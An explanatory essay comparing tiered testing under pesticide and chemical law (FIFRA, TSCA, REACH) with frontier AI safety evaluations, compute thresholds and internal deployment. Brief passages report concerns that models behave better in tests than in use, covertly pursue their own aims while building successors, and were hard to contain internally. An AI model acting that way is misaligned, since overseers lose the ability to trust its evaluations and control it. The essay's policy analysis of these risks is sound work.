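# Tiered Testing in Chemical and Pesticide Regulation as a Model for Evaluating Frontier AI

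## How chemicals, pesticides and frontier AI models are regulated

Tiered testing is a way of deciding how much evidence a regulator needs about a product before people use it. Every product goes through a basic set of tests, the first tier. A worrying result, or a plan to use the product widely, triggers a further tier of compulsory tests, which are usually slower, more expensive and closer to real conditions. Pesticide regulators have long worked this way, and companies that build the most capable AI systems now stage their safety tests in a way that looks similar. How much one field can borrow from the other depends a good deal on legal detail, most of which comes from two American and two European laws.

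### Four laws

In the United States, a company may not sell a pesticide until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered, or licensed, it. This requirement comes from the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), which Congress passed in 1947 and overhauled in 1972. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for FIFRA, a pesticide is any substance or mixture intended to prevent, destroy, repel or mitigate a pest, and the term also includes defoliants and plant growth regulators. Because the definition depends on intended use, bleach is a pesticide when it is sold to kill bacteria on a kitchen counter but not when it is sold to whiten shirts. The chemical that produces the intended effect is the active ingredient; the finished product, including solvents and other additions, is the formulation; and the company that holds the registration is the registrant.

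An applicant gives EPA the complete formula, the proposed label and, if EPA asks, full descriptions of the tests behind the product's claims. According to EPA's *Summary of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*, the applicant must show that the product is acceptably safe. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, EPA must register the product if it performs as claimed, carries a proper label and will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a phrase that covers people as well as wildlife. EPA may not refuse a product merely because farmers could manage without it. Unregistered products are banned, with exceptions chiefly for experimental use and emergencies.

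Most other industrial chemicals fall under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which covers them from manufacture or import through disposal (Yen and Bowers, 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). The Act excludes food, drugs, cosmetics and pesticides, among other things, and its inventory of substances in commerce lists more than 83,000 chemicals, according to EPA's *Summary of the Toxic Substances Control Act*. A company that wants to make a chemical not on that inventory must notify EPA at least 90 days in advance and, since 2016, must also wait for EPA's answer. The original law required no minimum set of health and safety data and let production begin if EPA took no action within the 90 days, according to *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act*, by the campaign group Toxic-Free Future.

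The Lautenberg Act, which amended TSCA in 2016, ended that default. EPA (2016) described the new duty to decide on every chemical as a change in the fundamental nature of its review, and EPA (2024) wrote the duty into its procedural rules, with five possible determinations. Under the TSCA chapter of the U.S. Code, EPA can find that a new chemical presents an unreasonable risk, or that it is not likely to present one. Three findings fall between these two: that the information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or that large quantities of it will reach people or the environment. Only a "not likely" finding lets the company start without conditions. If EPA makes any of the three intermediate findings, it must issue an order that limits or prohibits production, and the company may proceed only within the order's terms. If EPA misses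 its deadline, it generally refunds the fee and must still make a decision.

TSCA may change again, though probably not soon. House and Senate committees released draft amendments to it early in 2026, and the law firm Wiley compared them in *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). After the November elections, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew EPA's power to charge fees but would likely leave the more substantive provisions alone.

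Under Regulation 1107/2009, a pesticide needs approval at two levels before it can be sold in the European Union. The Union approves the active ingredient, and each member state authorizes the finished products that contain it. To get an ingredient approved, a company sends a dossier of studies to one member state, whose officials have twelve months to draft an assessment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) circulates the draft to the other states and the public, organizes a peer review and publishes a conclusion. The European Commission then proposes a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it. Once the ingredient is approved, the company must get its product authorized in every country where it wants to sell it, although a country can recognize another's authorization if farming conditions are similar.

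REACH, the EU regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals, covers industrial chemicals in general. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and must supply more data at higher tonnages. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete, and the company may then sell the substance, even though no official has judged it safe. Authorities later evaluate some of the dossiers and substances. The Commission can restrict a substance across the Union, and companies need authorization for each use of a chemical listed as especially worrying.

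### Hazard, exposure and risk

All four laws depend on the distinction between hazard and risk, which everyday speech often blurs. Hazard is the harm a substance can cause, however unlikely that harm is. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches people or wildlife. Risk combines hazard and exposure into the likelihood and size of the harm under actual conditions. Concentrated rat poison in a sealed drum is a severe hazard but a small risk. A much milder toxin in a large city's drinking water could easily be a greater risk.

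The standard American procedure for getting from hazard to risk dates from 1983, when the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known in the field as the Red Book. A 2026 essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, recounts the quarrel behind it. Chemists had learned to detect substances at parts per billion, toxicologists had begun to suspect harm at low doses, and federal agencies were drawing wildly different risk estimates from the same studies because each extrapolated in its own way. Industry sued, and so did public interest groups. The Red Book gave them a common procedure in four steps:

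1. **Hazard identification** establishes whether the substance can cause a particular harm, such as cancer, at all.
2. **Dose-response assessment** estimates how the frequency or severity of that harm changes with the dose.
3. **Exposure assessment** estimates what doses people receive, how many people receive them and for how long.
4. **Risk characterization** puts the first three together into an estimate of harm, with a statement of how uncertain it is.

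The second step causes most of the difficulty. Suppose a solvent causes tumors in an extra 10 percent of rats at a daily dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, people near the factory take in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day, and rats and people respond alike. If risk falls in a straight line to zero, a dose 10,000 times smaller carries one ten-thousandth of the risk, or one extra cancer per 100,000 people. If the body can repair the damage below some threshold, and the neighbors' dose is under it, the expected number of extra cancers is zero. The rat study cannot show which is right, because detecting one extra tumor in 100,000 animals would take an impractically large experiment. Agencies therefore have to choose a curve, and the choice is partly a judgment about how much caution the public is owed. The Red Book committee accepted that such assumptions were necessary and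 wanted them stated openly. It also firmly distinguished risk assessment, which means estimating the harm, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it.

US pesticide law is risk-based and weighs risks against benefits. FIFRA's definition of unreasonable adverse effects requires EPA to consider "the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of a pesticide's use, so EPA can register a very toxic product if its label keeps exposure low and growers have good use for it. Pesticide residues in food must meet the stricter standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm. TSCA is also risk-based, but EPA must not consider costs when it judges a new chemical.

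The EU pesticide regulation adds a different type of rule, a hazard rule that bars active ingredients known or presumed to cause genetic mutations in people. It also bars ingredients that are known or presumed to cause cancer or damage reproduction, or that disrupt hormones, unless human exposure would be negligible. For ingredients in these classes, the regulator can largely stop after the Red Book's first step. Despite some of these bars, an ingredient can be approved for up to five years if nothing else will control a serious danger to plant health. Ingredients that pass the hazard rule still go through an ordinary risk assessment.

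The United States has used hazard-based rules too, not just Europe. The Delaney Clause, which Congress enacted in 1958, banned the approval of any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied it to artificial sweeteners based on rat studies, critics objected that no human would ever consume such large amounts. A hazard rule is quick to apply, and a company cannot get around it with an optimistic estimate of exposure, but it treats a trace of a substance the same as a large dose.

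### Frontier models and their tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add three other usual features: expensive research and development, abilities that can be used for harmful as well as useful purposes, and risks to whole systems as well as to individual users. Such a model differs from a pesticide most in its generality. A weedkiller's label lists the crops it is for, whereas a single model may draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer will not know all its uses at release.

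A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a beginner through the production of a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Testers may give the model exam questions or a long practical task. They may also "red-team" it, which means deliberately attacking it to find flaws and harmful behavior. A capability evaluation is what toxicologists would call a hazard test, because it measures what the model can do. Exposure corresponds to who can use the model, how widely and with what tools. A developer that limits a dangerous model to a few vetted customers reduces exposure without changing the hazard.

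A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking the results of such evaluations to safeguards and release decisions. The AI company Anthropic issued an early one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The company usually names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will require stronger safeguards, and tests its models against it. It must hold back a model that crosses the threshold until the safeguards are in place. The threshold resembles a trigger in tiered testing, but a large difference is that the developer typically sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

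### Earlier versions of the comparison

In a blog post titled *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Dodds (2020) compared the two as a thought experiment, with well-defined applications such as facial recognition and self-driving cars in mind. Dodds proposed that rival companies register their systems with a standard set of documents, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs.

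The last idea comes from the rules on sharing test data. REACH encourages companies registering the same substance to share data, largely to spare animals. Under FIFRA, companies can pay to rely on each other's data. The U.S. Code gives the company that submits the original data for a new active ingredient exclusive use of them for ten years. For other data, a rival may rely on the studies within fifteen years of their submission if it offers to pay. If the two companies cannot agree on terms within 90 days, either may call for binding arbitration. The rival's registration can proceed before the price is settled.

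Dodds conceded that sharing suits systems with similar data needs, and frontier models pose a further difficulty. Two manufacturers of one molecule can rely on the same toxicology study because they are selling the same thing. Frontier models differ from company to company, so a reassuring result for one is poor evidence about another. Rivals could more usefully share the test itself and the cost of building it.

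Others have used chemicals as a warning about AI. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has likened AI to asbestos, which was useful, hidden everywhere and very hard to remove. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* takes its title from PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found signs that low doses enlarged the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and PFAS later spread into food packaging, water and human blood. The essay is mainly about measurement. Harm from AI may build up slowly, as when a ranking system places certain job applicants a little lower every time, and firms with money at stake will try to influence how anyone measures it. The essay proposes the same remedy as the Red Book, which is to keep the estimate of a risk separate from the decision to accept it, so that whoever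 accepts the risk has to do so openly.

The essay's evidence suggests that this separation is fragile. Radiation regulators have for decades assumed that any dose adds some risk of cancer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and adopt threshold limits, without citing new data. A change in the second of the four steps can loosen a rule without anyone having to argue that people should bear more risk. The default assumptions in AI evaluations, such as how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous ability, seem no safer from that sort of pressure. The essay also acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Small adjustments can change how safe a model is, and restricting a system that produces text raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not.

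In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, recommended an FDA-like regime for AI to Congress, and several licensing proposals followed. Carpenter and Ezell draw on drug regulation to examine what such a regime assumes. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before going further, and uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. These two powers strengthen each other. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own, and a company with new products in development has reason to behave well because it will deal with the agency again.

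This works for drugs because the regulated product is a molecule that everyone can identify, the firms are known, and it is hard to run a clinical trial or market a medicine in secret. The likely harms, such as liver damage, are also familiar, and trials are large enough for statisticians to estimate how often they occur.

Frontier models fit these conditions badly. A customer can train a model further or connect it to new tools, which makes it unclear whether the result is a new product. A failed drug does no harm in storage, but a thief can copy an unreleased model and run it. Worse, nobody has a settled list of what could go wrong, let alone how likely each failure is. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave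 better in tests than in use, a problem toxicologists do not have with molecules. Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles.

Requiring approval for frontier AI models may be possible. Training one takes so much computing power that regulators might be able to detect it, and American drug law also developed in stages. It began in 1906 with no veto over most new medicines, added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Even the mature system has gaps. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

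Chemical law does not always combine the two powers that Carpenter and Ezell treat as essential, which are requiring tests and vetoing products. FIFRA and the EU pesticide regulation give officials both. TSCA lets EPA veto new chemicals but sets no fixed tests that every applicant must run, while REACH requires data from every registrant but leaves most substances without an official verdict. A government unable to meet the conditions for full approval of AI models could therefore start with one power and add the other as testing improves. Carpenter and Ezell see promise in learning from lighter rules like these, but they warn that the most severe harms may come first and be hard to recover from.

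## What decides how much testing is required, and when

Every tiered system has to set a company's testing requirements before there are any results, so it starts from a fact the company already knows. REACH starts from the number of tonnes of a chemical that a company makes or imports in a year, and US pesticide law starts from where people will use the product. AI laws have started from the amount of computation used to train a model and, in some American states, from the developer's revenue. Each of these facts is a proxy for danger. If the proxy is poor, a product can end up in the wrong group and may never face the test that would have exposed the problem.

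### Tonnage in REACH

REACH has four tonnage bands, which reachonline.eu's *Information to be submitted depending on tonnage* sets out. Each band adds an annex of tests to those of the bands below it:

- **1 to 10 tonnes a year (Annex VII).** The company measures physical properties such as water solubility and flammability. It also checks for skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, the effects of a single swallowed dose, harm to algae and small aquatic animals, and how readily the substance breaks down.
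- **10 to 100 tonnes (Annex VIII).** The company doses animals for 28 days, screens for harm to reproduction, looks for genetic damage in mammalian cells and tests fish. According to ECHA's *Practical guide for SME managers and REACH coordinators* (2016), it must also carry out a chemical safety assessment, which for a hazardous substance includes estimates of exposure and risk.
- **100 to 1,000 tonnes (Annex IX).** The additions in reachonline.eu's *Toxicological Information* include a 90-day dosing study and a study of development before birth.
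- **1,000 tonnes or more (Annex X).** The company must study development before birth in a second species, as ECHA's *How to address the information requirement on pre-natal developmental toxicity* explains. Some substances also need a cancer study.

In the upper two bands, a company registers a substance by submitting proposals for the most expensive tests instead of their results. It may start those tests only after ECHA approves the proposals, a rule meant largely to reduce animal testing. The company can therefore sell hundreds of tonnes of the substance before the 90-day study has begun.

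Similarly, when a company's production rises into a higher tonnage band, it must tell ECHA at once what further information it needs. According to the *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22* (2023) from Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, the company has three months to update its registration from the day it has all the new data. It may keep producing at the higher tonnage while it waits for a decision.

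Suppose one company makes 9 tonnes a year of a new solvent and another makes 11 tonnes of a very similar one. ECHA's *Practical considerations before testing* gives rough prices from a 2012 industry catalogue, excluding tests of physical properties. At those prices, the first company's eight tests cost about €31,000. The second company needs the same eight plus others costing about €220,000, including about €150,000 for the 28-day study and the reproductive screening. Its health tests take 11 to 14 months instead of six or seven. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025), its registration fee is €5,585 instead of €2,078.

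For that money, the second company and its regulator learn how daily doses of the solvent affect animals and whether it seems to interfere with breeding. Nobody has to test the first solvent for these effects, even though a worker who handles it may breathe in just as much. The cost of the extra tests also gives a company making 9 tonnes a reason not to make 11.

Tonnage stands in for exposure and takes no account of hazard. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) counted 5,744 substances that companies had registered only in the lowest tonnage band and with full Annex VII data. Companies had classified 85 of these as known or presumed to cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, but REACH did not require a chemical safety assessment for any of them. The true number of such substances may well be higher, because companies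 in this band do not have to run the studies most likely to reveal reproductive harm.

Other rules partly fill the gap. A separate part of REACH bars companies from selling such substances to the general public above set concentrations, and EU workplace laws require employers to replace them where possible or else limit workers' exposure. But each employer must work out the exposure from a general safety sheet. REACH required the Commission to review this exemption by 2014. The Commission had ordered three studies on it by 2020, and The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (August 2026) reported that no major changes to REACH were expected soon.

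Tonnage is a crude measure even of exposure. REACH counts it per company, so ten importers with 9 tonnes each bring in 90 tonnes and all stay in the lowest band. A thousand tonnes of a substance inside sealed factory equipment may reach fewer people than five tonnes in hairspray. REACH partly corrects for this by letting companies argue for fewer tests. *Information requirements for the technical dossier for registration*, from the French national research center CNRS, gives the example of a substance that workers are exposed to only a few days a month, under good controls, and whose maker may not need the long-term dosing studies.

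### Use patterns in American pesticide law

The American pesticide rules track exposure more closely, because they start from where the product will be used. eCFR's *Data Requirements for Pesticides* (2007), better known as 40 CFR Part 158, divides pesticide uses into 12 patterns, including food crops on land, forestry, nonfood crops in greenhouses and indoor use around food. An applicant identifies every pattern that the proposed label covers and looks up the matching columns in a set of tables, which mark each study as required (R), conditionally required (CR) or not required (NR).

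Under EPA's tables for experimental permits, the required tests depend heavily on the product's intended use. EPA requires a test of contact toxicity to honeybees if growers will spray the product on fields, water or forests, but not if they will use it only in greenhouses or indoors. It requires a study of fish in their first weeks of life for aquatic and forestry uses, but not for ordinary field crops. An insecticide needs 90-day feeding studies in a rodent and a second species if it is for food crops, but only the tests of short-term exposure if it is for ornamental plants.

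A test marked CR has a note giving the conditions under which it is required. Some conditions depend on the substance's chemistry. For example, a test for delayed nerve damage in hens is required if the substance is an organophosphate or resembles one. Others depend on how the substance behaves. EPA drops the study of build-up in fish if the substance dissolves less than 1,000 times as readily in fat as in water, if it breaks down in water with a half-life under five days, or if fish will not be exposed to it. Still others depend on earlier test results, which is how higher-tier tests become required.

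EPA waives studies in the tables that would be impossible or useless for a particular product, and it can require studies that the tables do not list. In Part 158, EPA warns applicants that the routine data may not be enough and encourages them to consult the agency before and during registration. Another advantage of use patterns over tonnage is that they are legally binding. A grower who sprays a greenhouse product on an open field breaks federal law, and a registrant who wants to add a new crop to the label must apply again with any data the tables require for that use.

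### Compute and revenue in AI law

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train an AI model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 and applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

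A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13, or 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Users would struggle to tell the two models apart, but only the developer of the second would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and evaluate the model for systemic risks.

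The two solvents are just as alike, so the AI Act's threshold is no more arbitrary than REACH's. But the two laws impose very different requirements above their thresholds. A company that reaches 10 tonnes under REACH faces a list of named tests, with published methods and approximate prices. The AI Act places a general duty on developers to evaluate models that reach 10^25 operations by state-of-the-art methods, and leaves them far more room to decide which tests to use.

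The European threshold is also open to exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model crosses it can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. One ground for designation is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access.

That criterion matters because tonnage is a proxy for exposure, while compute is a proxy for capability, which relates to hazard. REACH can place a substance in a tonnage band before anyone knows how toxic it is, and the required tests then assess its toxicity. The AI Act starts with a guess about hazard, based on compute. Tonnage also grows when a chemical sells well, which moves it up a band. A model's compute is largely fixed by the time it goes on sale, so a modest model that gains a hundred million users stays below the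 threshold unless the Commission intervenes.

Revenue is harder to defend as a measure of danger. It loosely tracks exposure because it rises with sales, but a revenue threshold mainly spares small companies. REACH also helps small companies, but it does so through lower fees. A micro enterprise pays €87 instead of €2,078 to register alone in the lowest band, but it faces the same testing requirements as a multinational. Under a revenue threshold, a well-funded company with no products yet could train a very capable model and avoid the heavier duties.

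### How well compute sorts models

Compute was a reasonable guide to capability when most developers used similar methods and progress came largely from bigger training runs. By early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that better methods could weaken that connection considerably. Its V3 model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with comparatively little further training. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then among the best models in the world, on many tests of mathematics and programming.

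DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows two other ways training compute can fail as a proxy for capability. One is that a model can perform better when it uses more computation to answer a question. An experimental version, R1-Zero, answered 71 percent of the questions on a hard school mathematics competition correctly. When the researchers had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7 percent, with no change to the model or its training compute.

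The other way is distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and it scored 72.6 percent on the same competition. When DeepSeek instead gave the original model the kind of training that had produced R1-Zero, it scored only 47 percent. A regulator who counts only the smaller model's own training misses much of the computation behind its ability.

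These results show that models on the same side of a compute line can differ greatly in ability. They do not show that R1 should have faced the full set of European duties, because a school mathematics competition does not test dangerous ability. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed line also errs in the opposite direction, catching more and more models that are well behind the best.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for a narrower use of compute. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy but would use it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then inform what safeguards a model needs. They favor compute mainly because it is convenient. It generally correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. A capability evaluation can't be done before training because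 it needs a model to test.

I find this persuasive, with a condition attached that the chemical comparison makes plain.

False alarms from a first filter are acceptable if the next test takes little effort, but the filter must miss few models, because those it misses get no further testing. This argues for a low threshold followed by a short capability test. A threshold of 10^24 operations would have caught V3 and R1, along with many unremarkable models that a short test could have ruled out.

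Compute would still not measure exposure, so the columns of Part 158 are a better pattern for this than the tonnage bands. A developer cannot list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, but it does know whether it plans to deploy the model inside the company, to vetted customers, to the public, or as open weights that anyone can download. Each of these could have its own column of required and conditionally required evaluations. A developer that wanted to move a model from vetted customers to the public would then have to complete the evaluations in the public column first, much as a pesticide registrant must complete the required tests before adding a crop.

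### Testing before a product goes on sale

A pesticide has to be tested in a field to learn how it behaves there. US law allows companies to run such tests before a pesticide is registered, but they generally need an experimental use permit to test it on more than ten acres of land.

The permit has its own data tables in Part 158, shorter than those for full registration. For a food crop, EPA asks for the product's full chemistry, short-term toxicity tests, 90-day feeding studies, and tests for mutations and harm before birth. It also asks for data on birds, fish and bees, and on how the substance breaks down and moves through soil. It seldom asks for lifetime feeding or reproduction studies at this stage, and it requires no data on the exposure of people who spray the product or enter the field afterward. If the company agrees to destroy the crop, it can skip the studies of residues in food.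 Most of the hazard testing therefore comes before the trial, and limits on the trial compensate for the missing exposure data.

Internal deployment is the nearest thing to a field trial for an AI model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. An internal model may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public one, and its most valuable use may be AI research. They worry most that a model could covertly pursue its own aims while helping to build its successors, and that a company could gain great power without anyone outside noticing.

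Several of the facts used to decide how much testing a model needs don't work for a model used only inside the company that developed it. Such a model has no customers to count and may bring in no revenue of its own. Compute is more useful here than in any other case, because the developer knows the figure before anyone in the company starts using the model.

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A rule that required testing only at release would let a company keep such a model internal indefinitely without any outside testing.

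Stix and colleagues looked to pesticides and new chemicals, among other fields, because harm from them, like harm from AI, can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. They recommend that companies test models for covert scheming before using them internally, limit who may use a model and for what, set up a board to oversee these decisions, and share the results with selected government agencies. They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that "deploy" could be read to cover internal use in most of them. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this requirement does not let officials refuse permission for that use.

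Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. REACH has a wait of the same length. A company that wants to make a new substance for product research can get a five-year exemption from registration by notifying ECHA, and it can normally start two weeks later. ECHA can use that time to impose conditions, such as requiring that only the staff of listed customers handle the substance and that the company collect any leftovers for disposal.

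Tests of a model can run far faster than a feeding study, so Anthropic's two-week wait may be long enough for useful ones. Its weakness is that no outside body can extend it or attach conditions to it. The wait also covers only capabilities research, so the company could use the model for other work in the meantime.

A closer equivalent of the experimental use permit would require a set of hazard tests before internal use and then limit the size of the trial. Instead of limiting acres, the permit could cap the number of copies running at once and restrict their access to the internet and their authority to change the company's own code. A rule that treated crops be destroyed is much harder to copy. A grower can plow under ten acres of treated wheat, but code and training data that a model has written may already be part of its successor by the time anyone finds a fault. The permit would therefore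 have to keep a trial model's work out of the next model until the tests were complete, but companies most want to use the model to help build the next one.

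## How one test result leads to the next in pesticide regulation

Tonnage, use patterns and training compute can determine only where a product's testing starts, and the results determine what happens next. American pesticide law has unusually explicit rules for choosing the next test, particularly for plants, fish and bees. EPA compares the dose that harms a species with the dose the species is likely to receive. If the two are too close, the company must run another test or accept limits on the product. EPA's program for finding pesticides that disrupt hormones was designed to work the same way, but it has largely stalled between its two tiers.

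### The risk quotient

Manufacturers carry out most of the studies, as EPA's *Ecological Risk Assessment for Pesticides* explains, and EPA's scientists reduce them to two numbers. For a pond, the estimated exposure is the concentration they expect after farmers have used the product as its label allows. The toxicity value for short-term harm to fish is the median lethal concentration, or LC50, which kills half the animals in a test. The test usually lasts 96 hours, and laboratories run it on a cold-water fish such as rainbow trout and a warm-water one such as bluegill. EPA uses the result for the more sensitive species. Dividing exposure by toxicity gives the risk quotient:

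**risk quotient = estimated exposure ÷ toxicity value**

Suppose EPA expects a peak of 20 micrograms per liter in the pond, and the LC50 for trout is 100 micrograms per liter. The risk quotient is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2. EPA then compares it with a level of concern, which depends on the type of organism and on what the agency is trying to prevent. EPA's *Technical Overview of Ecological Risk Assessment* gives these levels:

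| Organisms | Acute risk | Restricted use | Endangered species | Chronic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and wild mammals | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Fish and aquatic invertebrates | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Plants | 1.0 | none | 1.0 | none |

A quotient of 0.2 is below the general acute level for fish, so EPA would not presume a high risk to them. But it is twice the level for restricted use, which allows only certified applicators and people they supervise to apply a product, and four times the level for endangered species.

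These levels are easier to compare as the share of a population that would die. At a quotient of 1, half the fish die, by the definition of an LC50. Fish of the same species differ in how much poison they can tolerate. If their tolerances follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a tenfold change in concentration covers 4.5 standard deviations, then about 9 percent die at a quotient of 0.5, about one in 1,200 at 0.2, and about one in 400 million at 0.05. Nobody would notice the loss of one fish in 1,200 from a common species. In a species with only 2,000 fish left, it would mean one or two deaths, and EPA has to consider harm to individual members of a protected species.

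The quotient alone does not determine these percentages. If tolerances vary more widely, so that a tenfold change covers only 2 standard deviations, about 8 percent of the fish die at a quotient of 0.2. For this reason, the National Research Council recommended in 2013 that EPA follow up its quotients for endangered species with probability estimates (Levine, Giddings and colleagues, 2019, *Overcoming Challenges of Incorporating Higher Tier Data in Ecological Risk Assessments*).

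For long-term harm, EPA divides the estimated exposure by the highest concentration at which a laboratory test found no adverse effect. It uses the average concentration instead of the peak, over 21 days for invertebrates and about 60 days for fish. For endangered plants, it keeps the level of concern at 1.0 but divides by a lower toxicity value, usually the no-effect level.

EPA describes the level of concern as a policy tool for deciding whether to consider regulatory action, so a quotient above it does not by itself lead to a ban. If a quotient exceeds the level for endangered species, EPA usually declares that the pesticide "may affect" the species and looks more closely. Its staff check whether the species lives in counties where farmers grow the crop, how farmers use the product there, and what concentrations water monitoring has found. They may conclude, without another toxicity test,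 that harm is unlikely.

### How a ratio triggers a test

Levels of concern guide EPA's judgment about risk. The binding triggers for further tests on animals are in another section of Part 158 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the *Terrestrial and aquatic nontarget organisms data requirements table*. Several of these triggers are also ratios of exposure to toxicity.

Take the same pesticide, with its LC50 of 100 and its peak exposure of 20, and suppose it is for a field crop. EPA requires short-term tests on fish and invertebrates for any such product. It also requires an early life-stage test, in which a laboratory exposes fish eggs and follows their hatching, survival and growth. The results then determine three further requirements:

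- **Tests of the finished product.** The basic tests use the active ingredient. EPA requires short-term tests of the formulation as well if exposure is at least half the LC50. At 0.2, this pesticide escapes, unless it goes directly into water or another ingredient is likely to make it more toxic.
- **Long-term tests on saltwater species.** EPA requires these if exposure is at least one hundredth of the LC50, or if the LC50 is below 1 milligram per liter. The pesticide meets both conditions.
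- **A full life-cycle test on fish.** If the pesticide is likely to reach water, EPA requires this test once exposure reaches a tenth of the no-effect level in the early life-stage test. Suppose that level was 50 micrograms per liter and the long-term average in the pond is 10. The ratio is 0.2, so the company must run the test.

The last ratio is a fifth of 1.0, the level of concern for chronic risk. EPA would therefore not presume long-term harm to fish, but the company still has to test for it. The stricter trigger is reasonable because an early life-stage test ends before the fish can breed. A pesticide might leave young fish healthy at 50 micrograms per liter but stop adults from laying eggs at 15. The tenfold margin allows for harm that the earlier test could not detect.

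Other triggers combine several conditions. EPA requires long-term tests on animals that live in sediment only if exposure there exceeds a tenth of the LC50, the pesticide has a half-life of more than ten days, and it tends to bind to soil or dissolve in fat. The triggers for the most expensive studies have no numerical threshold. For example, EPA may require field tests on birds when a refined assessment "indicates a concern".

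### Plants

The clearest trigger is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nontarget plant protection data requirements table*, which covers plants the user did not mean to kill. For most outdoor products, Tier I consists of two tests on land plants and one on algae and other water plants. EPA's *Technical Overview of Ecological Risk Assessment* describes the land tests, in which a laboratory treats crops such as corn, soybeans and lettuce at a single dose. One test measures how many seedlings emerge and how well they grow over two to three weeks. The other measures how young plants respond when their leaves are sprayed. For water plants, the laboratory uses the highest application rate.

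If a land plant shows a detrimental effect of 25 percent or more, the company must run a Tier II test on that species. For a water plant, the trigger is 50 percent. Tier II repeats the test at several doses to find out how the damage changes with the dose and at what dose it stops.

For example, suppose duckweed grows 60 percent less than untreated duckweed in Tier I. The company runs Tier II and finds that 40 micrograms per liter halves the duckweed's growth, while 10 has no visible effect. The single-dose Tier I test could not have identified either concentration. If the pond contains 20 micrograms per liter, the risk quotient for ordinary water plants is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, which is acceptable. For an endangered water plant, it is 20 ÷ 10, or 2, which is twice the level of concern.

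The two percentages match the toxicity values that EPA uses in its quotients. For ordinary land plants, EPA divides the estimated exposure by the dose that causes a 25 percent effect. If the full field rate causes a smaller effect than that in a test, the toxicity value must be higher than the full rate. A hedge beside the field normally receives a fraction of that rate as drift and runoff, so its quotient will be below 1.0 and a Tier II test would not change the decision.

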